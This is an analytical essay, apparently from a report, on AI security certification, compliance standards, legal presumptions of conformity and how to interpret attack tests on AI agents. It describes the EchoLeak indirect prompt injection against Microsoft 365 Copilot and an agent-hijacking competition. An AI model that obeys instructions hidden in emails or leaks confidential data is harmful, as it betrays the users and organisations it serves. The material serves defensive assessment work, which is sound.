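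His main concern is how many roles AIUC combines. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it has certified. By Sigman's account, it also helps customers fix gaps before the tests. Outside firms audit the other evidence, with BSI, for example, assessing a company's governance, policies and operational controls. But AIUC itself runs the attack test, the part of AIUC-1 that makes it most valuable as evidence, and earns money from successful applicants. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

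AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would suffer if they certified weak agents. The strength of this incentive depends on who pays for the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $40,000 by certifying an agent that should have failed, and the agent's weakness adds $100,000 to expected insurance claims. If AIUC pays all the claims, it loses $60,000 overall. If other insurers have taken on 90% of the risk, AIUC pays only $10,000 and gains $30,000 overall. AIUC has no such incentive when a customer buys the certificate but not the insurance. A buyer could reasonably ask AIUC what share of the losses it would pay.

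Since July 2026, CSA has also let companies in its STAR registry display AIUC-1's certification mark beside their entry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). A listing can now show a machine-scored questionnaire next to the result of an attack test, so the number of badges is a poor guide to how much testing was done.

### Security concerns under perfect compliance

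All these schemes assume that an organisation that meets their requirements will be more secure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined this assumption by imagining an organisation that met every word of a standard and looking for what could still go wrong. They covered three US standards that predate the AI schemes: the tax authority's Publication 1075 on taxpayer data, the PCI DSS standard for payment cards, and part of the CIP standards for the electric grid.

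Six researchers, averaging 14 years' experience in digital security, read Publication 1075 line by line and each logged concerns independently. Smaller groups then read the other two standards. The researchers kept a concern only if everyone auditing that standard agreed on it, a rule they discuss further in *How to Hack Compliance*. Their agreement score, which corrects for chance and would be 1 if they always agreed, was about 0.8 for each standard. In all, they found 148 concerns that could exist in an organisation that fully complied.

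They sorted the causes into four groups. Some requirements would expose data directly, some were impossible to enforce as written, and some left out steps that a secure process needs. The rest were ambiguous, so one reader might do something safe and another something unsafe. OWASP's requirement to rotate agent credentials, which sets no interval, would probably count as ambiguous.

The researchers then asked four compliance experts about 49 of the concerns. The experts confirmed 36 (73%), judged 10 plausible and rejected 3. A concern counted as confirmed if an expert had seen security problems associated with it or if its effects were visible in a real organisation, whether or not anyone had broken in.

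The 73% does not apply to all 148 concerns, because the researchers gave priority to the ones they considered most serious. Two experts assessed the tax standard, but only one assessed each of the others. People who volunteer for such a study may also be unusually critical of standards, though Stevens and colleagues argue that the experts were probably biased in the standards' favor, since they earn their living from compliance. Requiring unanimous agreement would also have excluded some real concerns that one researcher doubted. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but only a very large bias could account for all 36 confirmed concerns.

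All four experts had seen auditors apply compliance documents line by line, although NIST objects that nobody should read a standard so literally. One organisation in the study had 10% of its workforce working on compliance alone. Organisations under that kind of pressure tend to do what the auditor checks.

The study shows that complying organisations can have security problems, but it doesn't compare them with organisations that ignore the standards, so it leaves open whether those have more. A standard with 50 flaws could still prevent hundreds of break-ins. The study led to at least one repair, a change to the payment card standard. However, the researchers found no established way to report a flaw in a standard, and they tried and failed to reach the tax authority.

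*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) applied a similar method to three AI documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) and the UK data protection regulator's toolkit on AI and data protection. It found 136 concerns and converted them into indices. By these measures, NIST's framework failed to address 69.23% of the identified risks, the UK toolkit left 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved, and ALTAI had the highest score for exposure to attack, at 0.51.

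The list of concerns is more useful than the indices. The decimal places in a figure like 69.23% may overstate its precision, since 9 out of 13 gives the same figure. If the count was that small, judging one concern differently would have moved the result by almost eight percentage points. The denominator is also a problem, because it includes only the concerns that the researchers identified. If they find 10 serious concerns in one document, 8 of them unresolved, and 100 in another, 50 of them unresolved, the first document has a gap of 80% and the second only 50%, although the second has over six times as many unresolved concerns.

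The three documents are also odd subjects for such an audit, because nobody can certify a company against any of them and none is mainly a security standard. NIST's framework scores low partly because NIST covers some security topics in other publications. Above all, the indices contain no information about attacks on organisations that used the documents, so they can't show whether companies that followed NIST's framework were compromised more or less often than those that didn't.

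### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer compromises

The most favourable figure for certificates comes from conventional IT security. Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for five basic technical safeguards: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. In 2024 the UK government reported that organisations with these safeguards in place made 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. If the safeguards caused the whole difference, they would prevent 92 of every 100 claims.

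Part of the difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that seeks a certificate. Suppose there are only careful and careless companies, and that 1% of careful ones and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they hold a certificate. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 30% of the others are, the claim rates are:

- certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
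- uncertified: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

Certified companies would then make 74% fewer claims even though the certificate had done nothing, which statisticians call a selection effect. In this example, selection could not produce the UK figure of 92%, because the gap would be only 90% even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless. Selection would have to be more extreme than this to explain the UK figure alone, which is some reason to think that the safeguards help.

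Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Some companies seek a certificate because they have just suffered a break-in, or because they handle sensitive government work that attracts attackers. These companies would make certification look less effective than it is. A fall in insurance claims also may not reflect an equal fall in compromises. Many small UK organisations receive free insurance with their certificate, and some may forget that they have it or decide that a small loss isn't worth a claim.

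Electrical safety offers an older precedent, dating to 1894, when insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues credit such standards with saving lives, citing a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparking. The laboratory introduced a standard for the breaker in 1996, and the US electrical code required it from 1999. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The breaker can't be credited with the whole decline, because other things also changed over those 23 years, including the wiring in new houses. But engineers had tested how the breaker works, so the trend wasn't the only reason to expect a benefit.

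Both precedents involve reliable safeguards, an advantage that AI certificates lack. A software update closes a known hole, and a breaker cuts off a current that behaves the same way every year. Prompt injection has no equally reliable remedy, and attackers adapt to the filters they meet. The success of Cyber Essentials is good evidence that a certificate can be worth having when it covers safeguards that work. It is much weaker evidence for the value of a management system certificate, because such a system may not lead a company to adopt those safeguards.

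An organisation can comply fully on the day of an audit and still be easy to attack in other months, which further weakens the link between compliance and security. Stevens and colleagues cite organisations that do the required work shortly before an audit and neglect it until the next one. They also cite the US retailer Target, which auditors certified against the payment card standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach.

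For AI, outcome studies of this kind hardly exist yet, and the schemes are too new for long insurance records. Better evidence need not take decades, though. Researchers could do the following:

1. Run the same hidden set of attacks on certified and uncertified agents that have similar tools and customers.
2. Test agents when their makers apply for a certificate, test them again a year later, and compare the change with agents whose makers applied a year later.
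3. Count incidents per task as well as per company, since an agent that handles a million emails has more chances to fail than one that handles a thousand.

The comparison with later applicants is the most valuable because both groups wanted the certificate. This removes much of the difference between careful and careless companies that would distort a simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents. AIUC already looks for gaps before repairs and attacks the agent afterwards, so it is well placed to run the same attacks at both points and publish the change. The results would show whether the repairs helped against those attacks, but an outside tester would need to supply new attacks to rule out the possibility that the agent had only been prepared for the known ones.

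A study like this would also provide the figures needed to calculate the likelihood ratio discussed earlier, which compares how often resistant and vulnerable systems conform. Until one is done, an assessor has to estimate the ratio, and should probably keep it close to 1 if certification did not include an independent attack on the system.

### Copilot's certificate and EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files, is a useful case because it had a serious flaw while it was certified. The flaw, EchoLeak, let an outsider obtain internal data by sending someone a crafted email. The recipient had to use Copilot later in a way that brought the email into its prompt, but didn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the flaw.

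| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Labs builds a working demonstration and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| 25 March 2025 | Microsoft announces Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| 9 April 2025 | Microsoft reserves an identifier for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711 |
| May 2025 | Microsoft deploys a fix on its servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim Labs make the flaw public |
| 20 November 2025 | Microsoft announces STAR for AI Level 2 certification |
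| 2026 | Auditors recertify Copilot with no nonconformities |

The dates of the report and the repair come from Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, a detailed study of the case. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* says a full solution took five months, which fits the time from the report to the public announcement better than the time from the report to the fix in May. Either way, the flaw was open on the day Microsoft announced the certificate, and Microsoft had known about it for roughly two months or more.

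The auditors did not necessarily miss the flaw that Aim Labs reported. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025), names Mastermind as the certifier but gives no dates for the audit, so Mastermind may have finished collecting evidence before Aim Labs made its report. Even if the auditors had seen the report, an open flaw would not automatically have been a nonconformity. They would have asked whether Microsoft had a process for handling such reports and was following it. Microsoft fixed the flaw before it was made public, which could count as evidence that the process worked. Four months is a long time to fix a critical flaw in a service that Microsoft can update itself, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no deadline for repairs.

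Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The flaw's record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft judged that an attack could affect components beyond the vulnerable one and alter some data, while the US database assumed neither. The record lists no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft said it had found no evidence of real attacks. They also explain that an attack would have left the victim no visible sign, so the public has to rely largely on Microsoft's own logs.

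Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, another that removed external links from answers, and a rule that restricted which websites could supply images. An auditor with a checklist could have found all three in place, but the demonstration got past them all. Reddy and Gujral match each stage of the attack to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, including AC-4 on information flow and AC-6 on least privilege, so the relevant requirements existed before the flaw did. Until Aim Labs tried, nobody had established whether Copilot's safeguards met their purpose against a determined attacker.

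Microsoft announced its STAR for AI Level 2 certification on the day the programme opened (Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*), so it qualified under the original rules, with an ISO certificate and a machine-scored questionnaire. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit produced no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement, for the second year running. The audit covered areas such as governance, risk assessment, human oversight and supplier management. Like the first clean result, this one does not rule out undiscovered flaws like EchoLeak.

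In Herley's terms, the case refutes the claim that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is sufficient to keep a product free of critical flaws, though few auditors would have made that claim. It is more useful as a warning to buyers. Microsoft's announcement has the product's name in its title, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the announcement for a certificate of the product's security.

A single case can't show whether certification reduces the number of flaws. Suppose that, in one year, researchers find critical flaws in 40 of 100 uncertified assistants and 5 of 20 certified ones, including Copilot. Certified assistants do better, at 25% against 40%. If researchers instead find flaws in 10 of the 20 certified assistants, certified assistants do worse, but the facts about Copilot are the same. A fair comparison would also require researchers to examine all the assistants equally closely.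 Over 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, which makes it a more attractive target for researchers than a small company's product. An obscure assistant may have no published flaws because no one has looked for them.

The case also does not show what would have happened to Copilot without a certificate. Preparing for the audit might have sped up Microsoft's response or taken engineers away from the repair. To find out, someone would need internal records of how Microsoft handled similar reports before and after it set up the management system.

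How much of a company's data an attack like EchoLeak could reach through Copilot depends on the permissions the company sets, because Copilot can read whatever its user can read. According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, customers may use Copilot's certificate in their own compliance work but must engage an assessor to evaluate their own controls and implementation. If a company leaves files open to all staff, an attacker who manipulates one employee's Copilot could obtain any of them, and Microsoft's certificate would remain valid.

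## What weight standards carry in law and procurement

A certificate such as Copilot's affects what buyers believe about a product. Some laws also give a company an advantage for following a standard. In the EU, authorities presume that a system built to certain standards complies with the law. In Ohio, a company that follows a recognised security framework has a defence if someone sues it over a data breach. Standards also often describe common practice, which a court in an ordinary negligence case can treat as a sign of what reasonable care requires.

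### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, with safeguards that suit the circumstances and the risks. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and biometrics. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore falls under the article, but a chatbot that answers questions about products normally doesn't.

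Article 15 sets no test and no acceptable rate of successful attacks. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail. The European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission reviews each one before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, as the Commission restates it in its request for AI standards, high-risk systems that conform to a cited standard "are to be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, so far as the standard covers them.

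Sources differ on how strong the presumption is. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) says that a regulator treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Both descriptions are right about the start of a dispute, when the company need not prove its compliance from scratch. But an authority can still investigate, and Article 82 of the AI Act lets it demand action even on a compliant system if that system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

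No company can yet claim this presumption for AI cybersecurity by following a dedicated standard. The candidate, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is a May 2026 draft known as prEN 18282 and intended to support Article 15(5). The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments would have to wait for the next version.

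The Commission first cited a different standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that this standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that follows it can therefore be presumed to meet the quality management requirements without any presumption that its product resists attack.

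techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes ETSI's EN 304 223 as a set of minimum security measures, covering threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It is a European Standard, but not the missing one, because that status alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

| Document | Subject | Presumption under the AI Act, early December 2026 |
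|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | No; last known stage is a draft |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | No |

The European Union has also postponed the duties themselves. Article 15 was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment tool, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list late standards among the reasons for the change. An assessor who reports in December 2026 that a high-risk system fails to meet Article 15 is therefore describing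 a future problem, unless a contract already requires compliance.

The amendment also points to a second route to compliance, through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, which include most connected devices and commercial software. Under the new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that falls under both laws "shall be deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The recitals limit this to requirements that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers. An assessor should therefore check whether the declaration covers attacks on the model as well as ordinary software flaws. Standards for this route are also at an early stage. The first came out on 18 November, according to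 the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Following a standard can also affect who checks the product. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards choose a procedure without an outside assessor, and the amending regulation confirms that this option remains available when the product contains high-risk AI. Because so much depends on these standards, how private organisations write them is a public matter. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November.

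### Statutory defences in the United States

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, by contrast, matters only after a data breach. A business sued over the breach can escape liability if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms to an industry recognized cybersecurity framework". This is an affirmative defence, so the business has to prove that it conformed. Choi points out in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the first three of the six frameworks on the statute's general list are NIST documents, including SP 800-53 and its assessment guide, SP 800-53A.

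The safe harbour defence covers only tort claims (claims for wrongful harm outside a contract) which allege that poor security led to a breach of personal information. If hostile text in an email made a purchasing agent pay a false invoice but no personal data leaked, the defence would probably not apply. It also would not apply if a customer sued for breach of a contractual promise to keep data safe.

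Two states have written similar ideas into AI laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects defendants that discover their own violations through certain methods. One is red-team testing, which earns protection even if the defendant follows no framework. Another is an internal review, provided that the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

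The AI Act that Colorado's legislature passed in 2024 gave a company a defence if it found and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text shows how legislators can use standards, but it may no longer describe Colorado law.

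Colorado's law concerned discrimination by automated decisions, and the Texas law prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, so neither is mainly about security. A security assessor can give a company evidence for a defence under these laws, such as a dated red-team report and proof that the company fixed the flaws, but shouldn't describe either law as a general defence against claims over hacked systems.

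### Custom as a sign of reasonable care

A person harmed by an insecure system may sue for negligence where no statute helps. The claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts often look at what others in the same trade do. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, treats following custom as evidence of reasonable care and departing from it as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

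The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1932. The crews of two tugs had no working radios, missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt useful equipment. Likewise, a company whose agents log in with employees' passwords could not defend itself by showing that many others do the same, especially after NIST had criticised the practice.

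A standard is also only indirect evidence of custom. OWASP can recommend a safeguard that hardly anyone has adopted. To prove custom, a claimant needs evidence of what companies do, such as surveys, product settings or testimony from people in the trade. A standard can still show that the company could have known about the danger and a way to reduce it.

Judges sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a company could hold its AI agent's large payments for approval at a cost of €6,000 a year, and this would cut the annual chance of a €500,000 fraud from 4% to 1%. The hold would reduce the expected annual loss by €15,000 (3% of €500,000), which is more than it costs, so leaving it out looks careless. Attack tests can inform these probabilities, but someone also has to estimate how often real attackers will try. A standard that only recommends approval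 for large payments contains none of these figures.

### Choi's objection and the case for a common core

Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues that NIST's frameworks can't fill the role Ohio's legislature gave them, because a standard of care has to separate adequate from inadequate conduct. The frameworks are voluntary, set no minimum requirements and let each organisation choose its own goals, so almost any company can claim to follow them without changing anything.

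One entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework advises organisations to mitigate newly found vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks, and refers to three controls in SP 800-53. Under those controls, the organisation sets its own metrics, review schedule and repair deadline. A company that allows seven days to fix a serious flaw and one that allows 180 can therefore both follow the entry. The AI Risk Management Framework also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

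Choi thinks this openness reflects experience more than timidity. After a 1965 law required NIST to develop federal computing standards, the agency published 27 in the first decade and 97 in the second. Most of the early ones dealt with simple things like magnetic tape and punch cards. NIST found no meaningful consensus on how to develop good software, and it has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards. Choi argues that if NIST could not find a consensus when its powers were greatest, courts should not pretend that its newer frameworks contain one.

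Some of the evidence against the frameworks is weaker. Choi cites commentators who found that reported security incidents rose by more than 1,120% between 2006 and 2014, while US agencies were managing risk under a federal law that took a similar approach. Attacks and the willingness to report them may also have increased, so the rise doesn't show that the approach failed. But it does mean that nobody can cite those years as proof that the approach worked.

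The opposing view is that the frameworks agree on enough to define a recognisable duty. Choi quotes William McGeveran, a law professor, who sees a "broad consensus among security experts about the core elements" of data security in NIST's framework and independent industry standards. Scott Shackelford and two co-authors found that state laws seem to be converging on some combination of NIST's framework and the controls published by the Center for Internet Security. On this view, a court doesn't need a single precise text. If every major framework includes knowing what systems a company has, limiting access and fixing known flaws, a company that did none of these things was careless.

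This reply works well for extreme cases. A company with no process for receiving reports of flaws would fall short under any of the documents. But the documents agree mostly on which subjects to address, and much less on how much an organisation must do about each. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and a court couldn't determine from a shared duty to repair known flaws whether that was too long. Charlotte Tschider, whom Choi also cites, warns that such flexibility makes it very hard for courts to decide whether an organisation's practices were reasonable. The frameworks also refer to one another, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

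Researchers could test the convergence claim by assessing the same 30 companies against each framework on Ohio's list. If the same companies passed under every framework, a court could say the frameworks share a common core. If a company could pass under one framework and fail under another, the legal defence would depend partly on which framework the company had picked.

Another proposal, from Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky, is an "inverse safe harbor" that would make developers automatically liable for specified worst practices. Choi doubts that a NIST framework could serve as the minimum standard for such liability, because there is no clear evidence that companies that ignore it do worse. This objection applies less to a specific practice that a test can show to be dangerous, such as giving an agent a permanent key that works from any machine.

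Choi's criticism is strongest against the general frameworks. NIST's password rules, which use SHALL and SHALL NOT, do separate conforming from nonconforming conduct, although a precise rule can still be a bad one. An organisation can also make an open-ended control precise by setting a specific value. Once the company with the document assistant had set a 15-minute limit for withdrawing access, an expert witness could compare the measured 52 minutes with that limit. The drawback is that a strict limit gives claimants something to use against the company that a vague one would not.

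### Disclosure duties and purchasing rules

California's SB 53, in effect from 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't specify which standards to adopt, but it requires developers to comply with their published frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. A voluntary document can therefore become enforceable when a developer commits in its framework to following it.

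Like questionnaire answers, the disclosure helps an assessor only if it includes something they can check, such as a yearly assessment of access to unreleased model weights against SP 800-53, revision 5. The law also mainly covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so the developer's disclosure may contain little about a customer's retrieval system or agent.

Buyers can demand more than the law does. Since 2014, the UK government has required Cyber Essentials certificates from suppliers for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. A supplier without one can lose the contract even if its systems would withstand an attack. The rule is still sensible for a department with hundreds of suppliers, because it can check a certificate in minutes, while testing every supplier could take years.

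Choi reports that cost overruns from mandatory federal software standards helped turn US policy against them. Since 1995, federal agencies have generally had to prefer standards from private consensus bodies, unless these would be impractical or conflict with the law. A purchaser who copies a long catalogue of controls into every contract may also pay for many that the product doesn't need.

A contract should also state whether it means a fixed edition of a document or the current one. If a contract required "current NIST password guidance", a supplier that still forced periodic password changes could have been in breach once NIST banned them in 2025.

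### When the legal answer and the test result differ

Suppose the Commission cites the finished version of prEN 18282 in 2027 and the recruitment tool's maker follows it completely. A tester then hides instructions in 100 CVs, and the tool ranks 30 of them higher than it should. This result wouldn't automatically end the legal presumption. An authority would have to examine it and decide whether it shows that the tool falls short of Article 15.

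The maker of a tool with a 30% attack success rate would have a serious argument that the tool still conforms to the draft. According to the draft's introduction, its measures aim at appropriate resilience and come with no guarantee "against all possible attacks". Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. But the draft also calls for adversarial testing and acceptance criteria, so the 30% rate would at least raise the questions of what limit the maker had set and why its own tests had missed the weakness.

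A presumption also covers only what its standard covers. The draft leaves conventional security of servers and networks to other documents, so conformity with the draft would be no defence if an attacker stole every applicant's file through an unprotected database. The draft has a clause on threats to generative models, but its main headings follow the older categories in Article 15, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. An assessor would need to check how far the final text deals with prompt injection before treating the presumption as relevant to the hidden instructions.

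A secure product can also lack the presumption of conformity. A small company might build a tool that resists every attack its testers try, but without following any harmonised standard. The company would then have to demonstrate compliance by other means, which could cost more than following a standard, even if its tool were harder to attack than a competitor's tool that has the presumption.

A new attack can make a technical finding out of date overnight, but the legal presumption of conformity normally lasts until the Commission withdraws or restricts the standard's citation. Ohio's law separates conformity from security by design, because a company needs the defence only when someone alleges that its security failed. A court could accept both that the company conformed to SP 800-53 and that an attacker took 50,000 customer records.

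An assessor should therefore report a claimed presumption and a test result separately. The company's lawyers can then decide how the result affects the presumption while its engineers start on the repair.

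## How standards and attack tests are combined in one assessment

The owner of a system has to use the results of both the standards review and the attack tests to make one decision, such as whether to connect the system to real accounts. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. Most claims worth making are too broad for one piece of evidence to support, so the case divides the main claim into supporting claims that can be checked separately.

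Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this structure in its section on models that might act against their developer's intentions. The section has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and one of the eight is that the threat modelling is sufficient. A security case needs a similar claim, because testers can only try attacks that somebody has thought of.

### An assurance case for an email agent

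Suppose a company wants to give its staff an assistant that reads their email and can send messages for them. The software marks incoming mail as untrusted text before the model reads it, and holds every message to an outside address until the user approves it. The company's main claim is:

> An outsider who sends a user 100 hostile emails in a month has at most a 5% chance of making the assistant send confidential text outside the company.

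The claim specifies an attacker, a harm, a period and a limit, so evidence could refute it. The company had to choose the 5% limit itself.

| Supporting claim | Use of standards and guidance | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor has considered the ways this attacker could cause the harm | Threat lists from OWASP, MITRE and NIST | How data flow through this assistant |
| Holding outside mail for approval would prevent the harm if the hold worked | Advice on excessive agency; wording for the requirement | Whether text can leave by a route other than email |
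| The hold works for every outgoing message | The requirement to test against | Attempts to send by every route |
| Hostile emails rarely get past both the model and the user | Reasons for the choice of attacks | How often the attacks succeed |
| The results still apply to the version in use | A rule for when to retest | Version records and new test results |

If the hold covers every route, a hostile email does harm only when it deceives the model and the user then approves the message. The attack tests give an upper bound on how often that happens, and the version records show that the tested assistant is the one staff use. The argument holds only if all five supporting claims are true. If an assessor is 95% sure of each and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only 77% sure of all five (0.95⁵).

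Standards are most useful at the start of an assessment, when the assessor can take threats from their lists and check which ones fit the system's design. In their chatbot trial, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz mapped where data entered the system and identified instructions hidden in customers' emails as a likely threat before they attacked anything. Guidance can also justify the test plan. If the client asks why half the trials used hostile email, the assessor can cite OWASP's ranking of prompt injection, which is a better reason than habit. The documents offer little guidance on behaviour that varies between runs, so the assessor has to work out the number of trials separately.

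This reading cannot establish that the hold works, so the tester has to try a new message, a reply, a forwarded message and a calendar invitation, and check the mail server's log each time. Asking the assistant whether it would leak a message is not enough. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which a model that refused in text did not reliably refuse when using tools. They also propose keeping a minimum bundle of evidence for every action that changes something. For a sent email, the bundle could include the message that prompted it, the final text, and the time of the user's approval.

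### Attack success rate and unsafe action rate

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Testers have to decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The researchers calculated this rate from all attempts, but participants submitted only 67,634 for judging, because they could pick the promising ones after seeing the agent's response. Dividing the successes by submitted attempts would have given 12.8%.

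Many tasks can also be vulnerable even when the success rate per attempt is low. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, at 0.5%, yet participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The rate per attempt is useful to an owner who faces one careless attacker, but an owner who faces a persistent one needs the number of scenarios that eventually fail.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the unsafe action rate as the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that breaks policy. The scenarios include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, so the measure also captures harm that no attacker caused. A supplier could truthfully quote either this rate or the share of individual actions that comply, and the two can differ greatly. If an agent takes 20 actions in each of 100 scenarios, and one action breaks policy in each of 5 scenarios, the unsafe action rate is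 5%, but 99.75% of the actions comply.

The competition shows why an assessor may need both rates. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met further criteria, such as concealing what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other criteria, which left a success rate of 8.5%. For the company with the email assistant, the 16% figure is more relevant, because a confidential message has leaked whether or not the assistant mentions it.

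### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose the tester sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If every email had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no success would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer and is easy to do in one's head.

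An attacker with a 1% chance of success per email has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The clean test is therefore compatible with a risk far above the company's 5% limit. To stay within that limit over 100 attempts, the chance per email must be no more than about 0.051%, and the tester would need roughly 5,840 trials without a success to show that.

Testing the two safeguards separately takes less work. If the model obeys none of 300 hostile emails, the upper bound on its obedience rate is about 1%. If users approve none of 60 harmful drafts that the tester planted among real ones, the upper bound on their approval rate is about 5%. Multiplying the bounds gives 0.05% per email, or about 5% over 100 emails. Confidence in the combined bound is slightly lower, because there is up to a 10% chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong.

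The multiplication also assumes that the planted drafts are as convincing as the ones a real attack would produce. An email that imitates a routine question from a supplier could fool the model and the user for the same reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes a similar pair of layers, one that inspects incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions. An attacker has to get past both, but their failures aren't necessarily statistically independent.

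The 300 trials must be independent too. Sending 30 emails ten times each may amount to only 30 trials, as with repeated questions about one restricted file, and that would raise the upper bound to almost 10%.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the bound

The bound applies to future emails that resemble the ones in the test. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 works against the assistant. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of finding none that work, and can correctly conclude that random wordings succeed less than 1% of the time. An adaptive attacker studies each failure, changes the wording and tries again, perhaps on a private copy of the assistant. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, that wording may succeed close to 100% of the time against every other user.

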